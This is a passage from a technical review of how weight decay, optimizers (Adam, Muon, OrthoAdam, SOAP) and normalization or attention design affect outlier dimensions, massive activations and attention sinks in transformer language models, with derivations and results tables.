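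The evidence on weight decay comes from quantization, which stores a trained model's numbers in fewer bits. Extreme activations make this harder, so researchers sometimes use the performance lost to quantization as an indirect measure of outliers. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) trained models with 6 billion parameters and converted both weights and activations to 8-bit integers. The models lost an average of 1.36% of their performance on eight tasks when trained with a weight decay of 0.001, compared with 0.09% when trained with 0.1.

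Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that outlier dimensions depend on how a model is trained, not on its size alone. But when they tried to count outlier dimensions, the usual threshold of 6 was too high for every model they had trained. None of the several adjusted rules they tried gave counts that clearly correlated with the damage from quantization. Their experiment shows that weight decay makes a model easier to quantize, but not that it does so by removing outlier dimensions.

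Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, also found less damage with more weight decay, among models with 160 million parameters and similar loss. The learning rate had a larger effect, with less damage at higher rates. This may be consistent with the finding that higher rates increase outliers, because their main method, GPTQ, reduces the precision of the weights only, so large activations should matter less. They suggest that high learning rates lead to weights that can be altered slightly with little change in loss, which would make rounding less harmful.

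Even when activations are quantized too, stronger outliers don't always mean more damage. In the 125-million-parameter model, the higher learning rate raised kurtosis but lowered the perplexity after 8-bit quantization from about 106 to 59. Before quantization, both versions had a perplexity of about 15.5. Studies that measure only quantization damage are therefore weak evidence about outliers, and even weaker evidence about sinks.

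### A balance between growth and decay

The gradient-sink theory of Chen, Lin and Yao doesn't explain what stops massive activations from growing. McClendon and colleagues propose that weight decay limits them. In their model, AdamW's updates increase the weights that write a massive activation while decay shrinks them, and the activation peaks when the two effects are equal.

Let w be all the weights that write into the massive channel, and let u be the update m/√v that AdamW computes for them. A training step replaces w with w − η(u + λw). If we leave out a small term in η², the squared length of w changes at each step by

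−2η (w · u + λ‖w‖²)

Now define the growth rate G = −(w · u) / ‖w‖², which measures how strongly the updates push w further in its own direction. The change becomes

2η ‖w‖² (G − λ)

The weights grow while G is greater than λ, shrink while G is smaller, and peak when the two are equal. The learning rate multiplies both the growth and the decay, so in this model it affects how soon the weights peak but not how large they get. Low learning rates may have given smaller activations in the large runs because those runs ended before the peak. Sun and colleagues report only final values, so this is a guess.

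The height of the peak depends on how the push changes as the activation grows. McClendon and colleagues assume that the size of the activation, M, is proportional to ‖w‖, and that the push on the length of w is proportional to some power of M. With the constants gathered into c, the balance is

c · M^q = λM, which gives M = (c/λ)^(1/(1−q))

If the push were constant (q = 0), the peak would be c/λ, and quadrupling the decay λ would cut it to a quarter. If the push weakens in proportion to 1/M (q = −1), the peak is √(c/λ), and quadrupling λ halves it. For example, with c = 1,000 and λ = 0.1, the peak is √10,000 = 100, where the push (1,000/100) and the pull (0.1 × 100) are both 10. With λ = 0.4, the peak is √2,500 = 50, where both are 20.

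To find out which case applies, McClendon and colleagues trained with λ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The peak height was proportional to λ raised to a power between −0.51 and −0.57, depending on how they estimated it. This is close to −1/2, so they set q to −1. With the measured powers, four times the decay would cut the peak to between 45% and 49% of its height. Each doubling of λ also made the peak come earlier by about the same number of steps. With no decay, no peak appeared by the end of the run.

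### How good is the model?

McClendon and colleagues chose q to fit the power of −1/2, so the match is not a successful prediction. But the choice has a consequence they could check. If the push is proportional to 1/M, M² grows by the same amount at every step until decay becomes important, so M should grow as the square root of time. The length of the writing weights did follow a square-root curve before the peak.

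However, a simpler process, a random walk, would produce the same two patterns. If the updates had no consistent direction, each would still add a roughly fixed amount to ‖w‖² on average. The length of w would then grow as the square root of time and, with decay, level off at a value proportional to λ^(−1/2). The derivation leaves out the η² term that describes this growth. The two exponents alone therefore can't show that training pushes the massive channel to grow.

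Measurements in Pythia-410m are better evidence that updates push the weights that write the large channels in a consistent direction. McClendon and colleagues estimated G for these weights and for those that write randomly chosen channels at steps 16,000, 32,000 and 48,000. G was above Pythia's weight decay of 0.01 for the large channels and close to zero for the random ones. If the updates had no consistent direction, G should be near zero for both.

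The push depends on AdamW's division by √v, which amplifies the small but steady gradients on these weights. Without that division, the same gradients gave a growth rate of about 0.0001, a hundredth of what would be needed to offset the weight decay. Another optimizer would use a different learning rate and weight decay, so this comparison doesn't show what would happen without AdamW.

### Switching off decay near the peak

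McClendon and colleagues also changed weight decay partway through training. They took a checkpoint of the 51-million-parameter model close to the peak and trained two copies of it for 8,000 more steps, one with decay and one without. Both copies trained on the same batches in the same order and kept the optimizer's running averages.

Without weight decay, the median activation size at the sink token kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% under a constant learning rate and by 18% under the normal declining schedule. Since the copies differed only in weight decay, weight decay caused the median to turn downwards, and the declining schedule made the fall steeper.

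The result is less clear for the massive activation itself, which was noisier than the median. With weight decay on and a constant learning rate, it levelled off instead of falling. The experiment supports the claim that decay stops massive activations from growing, but it doesn't show that decay alone shrinks them.

Other sizeable channels also shrink late in training, as the massive channel does. In the original run, all 98 sizeable channels in layer 2 grew and then shrank, as did 382 of 398 in layer 5. The larger channels tended to peak later. The eight largest ended the run at between 78% and 89% of their peak size.

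### Why do the activations shrink later?

McClendon and colleagues found that at the standard weight decay setting, λ = 0.1, the massive activation declined even though the weights that write it grew, so shrinking weights don't explain the decline. The length of those weights rose by 6%, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The activation is the product of the two, so it dropped from about 45 to 37, or by almost a fifth. The weights shrank only when decay was strong.

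McClendon and colleagues don't know why the same weights come to produce less activation. A channel's value depends on both the weights that write to it and the inputs to those weights, so decay could act on the earlier parts of the network that supply those inputs. That would fit the continuation experiment, but the researchers did not test it.

This finding is also a problem for the balance model, which puts the peak at the point where the writing weights stop growing. With λ at 0.1, the weights kept growing after the activation had peaked. McClendon and colleagues apply the model only to the rise and the peak, because the activation is no longer proportional to the weights during the decline. But if the weights were still growing at the peak, the push must still have been stronger than the decay, so at this setting the model is at best approximately right even for the peak.

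It is also uncertain whether the rule holds for large models. The activation of about 45 in the 51-million-parameter model is below the usual cut-off of 100, and many other channels in that model are nearly as large, whereas in fully trained Pythia models a few channels are far larger than the rest. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs confirm that removing weight decay makes massive activations larger, but they used only two values of λ, one of them zero, which is too few to test whether the peak is proportional to λ^(−1/2). That test would require several large runs with different non-zero values of λ, with measurements throughout training to catch the peak.

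## Does the optimizer cause outlier dimensions?

Adam, which AdamW combines with weight decay, is a major reason extreme values line up with single channels. In small models, an optimizer that treats all directions alike can remove most outlier dimensions. But the network's design also matters, and replacing Adam in only part of the network can leave outliers almost as strong as before.

### Why single channels should not stand out

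Suppose someone multiplies every vector h in a transformer's residual stream by a rotation matrix R. Each block reads from the stream through a weight matrix W_in and writes to it through another, W_out. Changing these to W_in Rᵀ and R W_out makes up for the rotation:

(W_in Rᵀ)(R h) = W_in h

Each block then computes what it did before and writes the result in the rotated coordinates. RMSNorm still divides by the same number, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Its gains scale individual channels, but one can multiply them into W_in before the rotation. The rotated network therefore makes the same predictions with entirely different channels.

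Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a 200-million-parameter model favoured particular channels. They call such a preference for certain axes a privileged basis. Without one, a feature should point in a random direction and add only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d channels. Their model had 1,280 channels, so a feature of size 100 should have added about 3 to each. But in a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels reached values beyond 6, far out in the tails of the distribution.

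They measured it with kurtosis, which they computed over the channels of one token and then averaged over many tokens:

kurtosis = mean((x − μ)⁴) / [mean((x − μ)²)]²

Here μ is the mean over the channels. Random directions give a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a normal distribution. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated their model's activations, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3. Some papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis", while the version in the learning-rate experiments above has a minimum of 1. Figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

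### How Adam breaks the symmetry

Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's typical size, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. For example, if two weights have a gradient of (10, 0.1), Adam's first step moves both equally far, because m/√v on that step is the sign of each coordinate.

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The same gradient has coordinates of about (7.14, 7.00), and Adam again moves equally far along both axes. Translated back to the original axes, this is a different step:

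| Optimizer | Step in the original axes | Step in the rotated axes, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−10, −0.1) | (−10, −0.1) |
| Adam | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

All steps are in units of the learning rate. Gradient descent takes the same step in both cases, while Adam moves the second weight in only one.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves a general version of this for models that multiply two weight matrices together. With gradient descent and two newer optimizers, Muon and Shampoo, rotating the weights rotates their updates in the same way. This isn't true of Adam or its relatives RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor. Singh also trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function because they differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the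 first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

Reordering the channels doesn't change how Adam updates each one, so Adam gives no particular channel an advantage in advance. Consistent with this, McClendon and colleagues found that which channels become outliers depends on the random seed. The largest channel in their 51-million-parameter model was number 207 with one seed and 263 with another.

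The rotation argument explains why large values would fall on single channels, but not why anything becomes large. Adam may contribute to that as well, because it amplifies small, steady gradients. In a three-layer toy model, Guo and colleagues found that training with plain gradient descent instead of Adam removed the massive activation at BOS. To explain this, they simulated a single number m, standing for the size of the BOS vector, whose gradient fades as training time t passes:

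log t / (√t · m³)

Under gradient descent, m grows only slightly faster than the eighth root of training time t, so training 256 times as long would only slightly more than double m. Adam keeps the step size constant as the gradient shrinks, so m grows linearly. This argument is heuristic, and it doesn't match the square-root growth that McClendon and colleagues measured.

### Ruling out other causes

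Elhage and colleagues first tested whether normalization caused the outlier dimensions. Their model used LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean over channels and gives each channel its own gain. They replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all channels and so treats every rotation of the activations alike. The new model performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was the same or slightly higher.

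They then tested whether rounding errors caused the outlier dimensions. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate channels. But rotating the trained model changed its loss less than changing the random seed did.

The third test used two new models with fixed random rotations built in before training. In the first, every block rotated vectors by the same matrix on the way in and back on the way out. The residual stream then had a kurtosis of about 3, but in the blocks' own coordinates the outliers were as strong as usual. In the second model, every read and write had a different rotation. The stream's kurtosis was again about 3, but this time there were only small outliers even in the blocks' coordinates.

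We would expect this if Adam causes the outliers. Adam updates the weights in the blocks' coordinates, so it should produce outliers in those coordinates. When each block has different coordinates, the blocks can't keep reinforcing the same channels.

Both rotated models reached the same loss as the ordinary one, so a transformer of this size doesn't need outlier dimensions in its residual stream. A transformer that develops them during training may still come to rely on them.

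Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had not trained a model without it. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model to write children's stories, using either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The model's excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD. Both optimizers reached the same loss, so worse training doesn't explain the difference. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to get there, which explains why nobody has repeated the comparison on a large language model.

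### Adam in rotated coordinates

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for an optimizer as fast as Adam whose updates aren't tied to the model's coordinate axes. Their OrthoAdam applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They combined it with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator.

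The table shows GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, all with a single normalization gain. The fourth column is the share of cases, over all heads and positions, in which the first token gets the most attention.

| Training | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token gets most attention | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax, Adam | 515 | 142 | 53% | 22.9 |
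| Softmax-1, Adam | 175 | 144 | 2% | 22.7 |
| Standard softmax, OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 42% | 23.1 |
| Softmax-1, OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 2% | 22.8 |

Softmax-1 alone nearly eliminates the sink and weakens the outliers at the first token, but leaves outliers at other tokens unchanged. OrthoAdam alone does roughly the opposite. This suggests that outlier dimensions and the massive activation at the first token have partly separate causes, and that the optimizer matters more for the outlier dimensions.

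However, the result didn't hold for the Llama-type model of the same size. OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis at ordinary tokens unchanged at 170, and only combining it with softmax-1 lowered it, to 7. In the largest model, a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 elsewhere, without raising perplexity. Kaul and colleagues did not test the changes separately at that size.

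A low kurtosis could also mean that a rotation has spread one huge value over many channels. Rotation alone can't explain the drop in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where the largest first-token activation fell from 56,798 to 182, because spreading the original value evenly over 2,000 channels would still leave about 1,270 in each. The vector must also have become shorter, and softmax-1 may have caused this by removing the sink.

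Further runs compared optimizers, all using softmax-1 and a single normalization gain. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, 5 with SGD plus momentum and 3 with OrthoAdam. The SGD model trained eight times longer than the Adam model and reached a better perplexity. When each channel had its own gain, as in ordinary Llama models, OrthoAdam lost its advantage and its kurtosis rose to 381.

Adam's preference for the original axes may also have benefits. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well when the parameter space is randomly rotated, and that broader rotations do more harm. In the table, OrthoAdam used alone has slightly worse perplexity than Adam, though the gap is too small to mean much. Neither result shows that the outliers themselves help.

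### Optimizer settings and block design

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024), another version of the learning-rate study above, tested less drastic changes. Adam's full update is m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that limits how much Adam amplifies small gradients. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes the update about 11 times smaller when √v is 10⁻⁶, but only 1% smaller when √v is 10⁻³.

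Raising ε in this way lowered kurtosis, on the scale that starts at 1, from 61 to 44 in the 125-million-parameter model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, average kurtosis over layers exceeded 600 with the smaller ε, while peak kurtosis was below 10 with the larger one. But the 7-billion-parameter model also learned much more slowly with the larger ε, which could account for part of the drop.

Replacing AdamW with SOAP had a stronger effect in the small model. SOAP runs AdamW in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients, whereas OrthoAdam uses random ones. Kurtosis fell from 61 to 5, and perplexity improved from 15.4 to 14.8. The model kept its ordinary pre-norm layout and softmax, so changing the optimizer can be enough at this scale.

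Changing the transformer blocks can also prevent extreme outliers. He et al. designed an "Outlier Protected" block that doesn't normalize its input. It scales down what each block adds to the residual stream and normalizes queries and keys to keep attention stable. In a 7-billion-parameter model built from these blocks and trained using AdamW with the usual ε, kurtosis stayed below 10 and the loss matched that of the standard design. That run covered only 6 billion tokens, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model gave similar results over 90 billion. AdamW therefore doesn't produce extreme outliers in every architecture, and He et al. attribute them to an interaction between the optimizer and pre-norm. They tested SOAP only in small models.

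An equation in the paper suggests how the two could interact. For n tokens with d channels, scaled so that the average squared activation is 1,

n²d · kurtosis + overlap between channels = overlap between tokens

The overlap between tokens is the sum of the squared dot products of all pairs of token vectors, including each vector with itself. The overlap between channels is the same kind of sum, taken over pairs of different channel vectors. If the network makes its tokens more alike, the right side grows, so kurtosis or the overlap between channels must grow too.

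A rotation doesn't change the right side of the equation, but it can shift the left side's total between its two terms. If every token has the vector (1.41, 0), kurtosis is 2 and the channels don't overlap. If those vectors are rotated to (1, 1), kurtosis falls to 1 and the two channels become identical. So the architecture may determine how similar the tokens become, and the optimizer may determine whether that similarity shows up as outlier dimensions. In models trained with AdamW, He and colleagues found that kurtosis and token similarity rose and fell together, and that both were highest in the same layer. This is a correlation, and the equation doesn't show which side drives the other.

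### Evidence from larger models

Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that weight decay makes models easier to quantize, also found that their 6-billion-parameter models lost more performance in quantization when trained in fp16 than in bf16, a number format that can represent much smaller numbers. Models lost less performance when trained with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient. The fp16 result doesn't contradict Elhage and colleagues, who tested a different question, whether rounding selects the axes.

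With the best settings, a model with 52 billion parameters lost only about a quarter of a percent when quantized. All these models used AdamW, so AdamW doesn't necessarily make large models hard to quantize. As with weight decay, though, the damage from quantization is weak evidence about outliers themselves. The study's results also differ from those of He and colleagues on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Ahmadian and colleagues found more quantization damage with more dropout, while He and colleagues found higher kurtosis, and usually more damage, without it.

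Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct large-scale test in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They used Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole. It decomposes the running average of the gradient as UΣVᵀ and drops Σ, the sizes of the gradient's separate directions, so the update UVᵀ is equally strong in all of them. They also changed the network, using a single normalization gain for all channels and adding a learned matrix that mixes the channels next to the embeddings.

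They tried different combinations in Llama-type models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 |
| Muon, but Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361 | 11.7 |
| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, one network change | 67 or 703, depending on the change | 11.2 or 12.3 |
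| Muon, Adam for the embeddings, both network changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Using Muon for everything except the embeddings lowered kurtosis by only 13%. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers spread through the network once they form anywhere, which would explain why a partial fix does so little. With all three changes, kurtosis stayed near zero even after training on 1 trillion tokens. After 4-bit quantization, that model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for an Adam model trained on the same number of tokens.

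The experiment shows that a model of this size can train well without outlier dimensions. Park and colleagues did not try Adam with both network changes, so we don't know whether Muon was necessary. Based on the results of Elhage and Kaul, a single gain alone would probably not have been enough to prevent outlier dimensions with Adam, but neither group tested the matrix next to the embeddings.

### Does Muon prevent outliers in practice?

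Muon is now used outside research as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the large Chinese models GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among those trained with Muon or a variant. It is hard to predict whether such models have weaker outliers, because studies of Muon have produced conflicting results.

*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimizers in models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate for each. Muon gave the lowest ratio of the largest to the median activation, and Shampoo gave the highest. Shampoo's result counts against a simple version of the rotation argument, because Shampoo, like Muon, is rotation-equivariant.

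The results may conflict partly because the two groups measured in different places. Vlassis and colleagues took the ratio at the input to the last linear layer, just before the model predicts a token, whereas He and colleagues measured throughout the residual stream. The second group found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the final layers. But they also found weaker outliers with a version of Shampoo than with its unrotated counterpart, so the disagreement remains open.

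The ratio also didn't predict quantization damage. Vlassis and colleagues matched the 1.5-billion-parameter models by loss before quantizing them to 4 bits. After quantization, the models trained with Shampoo, AdamW and Muon scored 63.9%, 62.5% and 47.8% respectively, even though Muon had an advantage on this measure of outliers.

*S2D* (2026) reports large activation outliers with both AdamW and Muon. In fine-tuning, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and almost no difference on the other two. These mixed results agree with the ablations by Park and colleagues, in which Muon prevented outliers only when combined with changes to the network.

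### Do sinks survive without outliers?

Attention sinks persist in the model that Park and colleagues trained without outliers. They found no activations more than six standard deviations from the mean. They then looked for sinks using a threshold on attention to the first token, as Gu and colleagues do, and found that many heads still concentrated their attention on that token.

In the Adam model, the heads produce the sink through a few very large channels in the queries and keys, which give most ordinary tokens strongly negative scores. In the model without outliers, many channels contribute and the scores are more balanced. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a sink at 0 with all other tokens at −5 gets the same attention as a sink at 5 with all others at 0.

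Sinks therefore don't require extreme values in single channels. This fits the V-scale experiment, where sinks remained although massive activations shrank. But Park and colleagues don't give a sink rate for either model, so sinks may have become weaker or less common when the outliers disappeared.

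## How much depends on normalization?

Normalization here includes both softmax and RMSNorm. Attention sinks depend mainly on softmax, and massive activations depend mainly on RMSNorm. Networks whose attention weights don't have to sum to one have almost no sinks and predict text about as well as networks with standard softmax. Results conflict for networks trained without RMSNorm.

### Attention weights that need not sum to one

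In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score:

aⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sⱼ))

An idle head can give every token a weight close to zero, as with softmax-1. Gu and colleagues trained their 60-million-parameter model with this and several other attention functions. The function ELU + 1 in the table is always positive and, like the sigmoid, approaches zero for very negative scores.

| Attention weights | Must they sum to one? | Sink rate | Validation loss |
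|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| ELU + 1 | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |

Sigmoid attention nearly eliminated sinks, but dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum brought them back. The constraint on the sum therefore matters more than the particular function. Whether the weights can be negative also matters. A variant that allowed negative weights had a sink rate of 0.2%, even though Gu and colleagues divided the weights by the absolute value of their sum whenever it exceeded one. Massive activations disappeared along with the sinks.

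For weights that don't sum to one, the sink rate uses each token's share of the total. The low rates therefore mean that the first token gets no preference, not just that all the weights are small.

The result held at 1 billion parameters, where sigmoid attention cut the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5%. The loss was slightly worse (3.10 compared with 3.07), whereas in the small model it was slightly better, but neither difference means much with one run per setting. The large model also remained stable during fine-tuning.

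### A learned key in place of the first token

Another approach keeps softmax but gives each head somewhere else to put unwanted attention. A key bias is an extra learned key k* that belongs to no token. If its value vector is zero, it only adds a term to the softmax denominator:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(q · k* / √d_head) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ))

Attention that goes to the key bias adds nothing to the head's output. Softmax-1 is the special case in which the extra score is always zero. Gu and colleagues compared key biases with similar additions:

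| Addition | Sink rate on the addition | Sink rate on the first token | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | Yes |
| Learned token before the text | 74.1% | 0.0% | Yes, at the learned token |
| Learned key and value in each head | 72.8% | 0.04% | No |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | No |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | Yes |

All five models reached a loss of 3.72 or 3.73. A learned key fully replaces the sink, while a learned value doesn't replace it at all. The difference between the learned token and the learned key also helps explain massive activations. The token enters at the bottom of the network, which must still turn it into a recognizable key in each head. The learned key is supplied to each head directly, so the network doesn't need a huge constant vector.

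Gu and colleagues then gave the key bias a fixed, nonzero value vector. With a value of length 1, 70% of heads still used the bias as their sink. That share fell to 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20, while the sink rate on the first token rose to 26%. The loss hardly changed. Heads evidently use the bias only if attending to it adds little to their output, and otherwise use the first token as their sink.

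A network can come to rely on added learned keys just as it relies on an ordinary sink. When the keys were removed from a trained model, it performed much worse, and the sink did not return to the first token.

In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) tested a simpler version, which adds exp(b) to the denominator, where b is one learned number per head. GPT-OSS uses the same design. In models with 124 million parameters, Wang's version cut the average attention on the first token from 6.0% to 0.5%. It also made the first token's value vectors 99% as long as those of later tokens, up from 42% in the ordinary model.

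The extra term absorbed 12% of all attention in models with 10 million parameters and 54% in models with 350 million. It lowered the loss by only 0.019 at the smallest size and 0.005 at 124 million. At 350 million the reduction was 0.010, but it ranged from 0.001 to 0.027 across the three seeds. An ordinary sink apparently works almost as well, which would explain why removing the need for one improves a model so little.

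### Gates that switch a head off

A gate lets a head produce almost no output wherever its attention goes. It multiplies the head's output oᵢ at position i by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token's normalized vector xᵢ:

oᵢ → σ(w · xᵢ) · oᵢ

Here σ is the sigmoid function and w is learned. In the earlier example with BOS, A and B, equal attention gave an output of (0.34, 1.33). A gate of 0.01 shrinks this to about (0.003, 0.013) without changing the attention weights.

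The gate also weakens the pressure to form a sink. The gradient on each attention score passes through the gate, so a gate value of 0.01 makes that gradient a hundred times smaller. If the gate learns to close early in training, the head gains little from moving its attention to the first token. This reasoning doesn't apply to gates added to a finished model, because its heads already use a sink.

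Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, used gates to make models easier to quantize. In Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT model, the largest value in the attention outputs fell from 340 to 8.7, and perplexity improved from 15.8 to 15.6.

They also tried stretching the softmax weights and clipping the result at zero, so that small weights become exactly zero. This cut the largest value in BERT from 735 to about 20. But in OPT it raised kurtosis from 1,778 to 19,728, which they could not explain.

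In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested many kinds of gate at a larger scale. The models in the table have 15 billion parameters, with 2.5 billion active for each token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The third column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
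|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| One per coordinate of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per coordinate, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| One per coordinate, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

To replace an attention sink, a gate must be able to close almost completely, separately for each head and depending on the query token. If the gate can only halve the output, the sink remains nearly intact. A gate with a fixed setting can't adjust to the token, for example by opening at an apostrophe and closing elsewhere.

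Gates on value vectors depend on the token being attended to, so they can't switch a head off for one querying token and on for another. These gates left much of the sink in place while the largest activation fell by almost 90%, much as in the V-scale experiment. Wang also found that gates computed from the value vector alone left a sink on the first token.

Sun and colleagues' results with 7-billion-parameter models are consistent with this. Gates with a fixed setting left the sink rate at 41%, and a single gate for all of a token's heads left it at 31%, compared with 6% for their other gates.

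These gates improved perplexity in the 15-billion-parameter models, but removing sinks is probably not the whole reason. The gate that never falls below 0.5 kept the sink but still gave almost half of the best gate's improvement. In Sun and colleagues' models, the gates that removed sinks improved perplexity by at most 0.1.

### Why RMSNorm invites huge values

Bondarenko and colleagues also proposed a link between the two kinds of normalization. A head can give other tokens almost no attention only if the sink's score is far above theirs. Normalization limits how much a large activation can contribute to that gap, so an earlier feed-forward block has to produce an enormous value to make the gap wide enough.

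A token enters the next block as nearly the same vector in every text only if one channel is large enough to dominate the others. For a rough estimate of the size required, suppose a token has 4,096 channels and all but one have a size of 1. The remaining channel needs a value of about 640 to account for 99% of the vector's squared length (640² ≈ 99 × 4,095), and about 2,000 to account for 99.9%.

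Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with three alternatives to the pre-norm layout. Sandwich normalization also normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream:

h ← h + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(h)))

The second alternative keeps the normalization of outputs but normalizes only queries and keys on the input side. The third replaces RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which treats each channel separately:

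DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

Here α, γ and β are learned. Tanh acts on each channel separately, so one channel can't affect another, and it levels off at 1 for large inputs. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, the vector (100, 1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46), whereas RMSNorm turned it into (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02).

| Layout | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
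| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

With all three alternatives, massive activations were much smaller, the sinks remained, and the models predicted text at least as well. Sandwich normalization limits what each block can write, because no channel of a normalized vector can exceed the square root of the number of channels, which is 64 here. With a gain of 1, at least 60 of the network's 64 blocks would have to write to the same channel to reach 3,818. Learned gains can raise that limit.

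With DynamicTanh, blocks can still write large values, but these bring little benefit. Once tanh has levelled off, a larger input barely changes the output, and a large value in one channel never suppresses the other channels.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the third row that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. The value of 92 may be low for another reason. Without normalization at the input, a huge activation would reach the value vectors and the feed-forward block at full size, where it could do a lot of damage.

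Sinks survive because none of these changes affects the softmax constraint. The sandwich model may even use the usual mechanism, since a value of 520 could still dominate a token's vector. The DynamicTanh model is better evidence that sinks can form in another way, because no channel in it can suppress the others. Sun and colleagues confirmed that its heads still use the first token as a sink but did not work out what makes the heads attend to it.

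In the older post-norm layout, normalization comes after the addition, h ← RMSNorm(h + F(h)), so it also rescales everything earlier blocks added. Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 13.5% with this layout, compared with 18.2% for pre-norm. Massive activations appeared in the vectors just before normalization, but not in the normalized vectors passed between blocks.

### Do outliers rescale the other channels?

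These experiments make massive activations look like a side effect of the pre-norm layout, but in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers are useful. A large value in one channel increases the number RMSNorm divides by, so the network can use it to shrink the other channels. The paper calls this outlier-driven rescaling and describes the same process in softmax, where a high score for the sink shrinks the weights of all other tokens.

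For this to work, the outlier shouldn't dominate the input to the next block. RMSNorm's gains can prevent that. In one of the models studied, most gains are close to 1, but the gain for the main outlier channel is as low as 0.004. With that gain on the first channel and 1 on the rest, the vector (100, 1, 1, 1) becomes about (0.008, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). The outlier channel is now smaller than the others, but the others are about 50 times smaller than they would be without the outlier. The sink token's short value vectors have a similar effect in attention.

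They also prove a bound on the size of the normalized vector. Let r be the outlier's share of the vector's length, g_max the largest gain, and ε the ratio of the outlier's gain to g_max. Then

rms(RMSNorm(h)) ≤ g_max · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

If ε is close to zero, the limit is 0.8 · g_max for r = 0.6 and 0.14 · g_max for r = 0.99. The bound shows that a network could control its scale this way, but it doesn't show that networks do. The small gains don't settle the question either, because training would probably reduce a channel's gain to protect the next block even if the channel had become large for another reason, such as the way Adam updates weights.

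Qiu and colleagues provide the main evidence, from models they trained with limits on outliers. Most of these models have 2 billion parameters and were trained on 120 billion tokens. Replacing the SiLU function in the feed-forward blocks with a sigmoid, which can't exceed 1, reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.975. Clipping activations during training also hurt performance.

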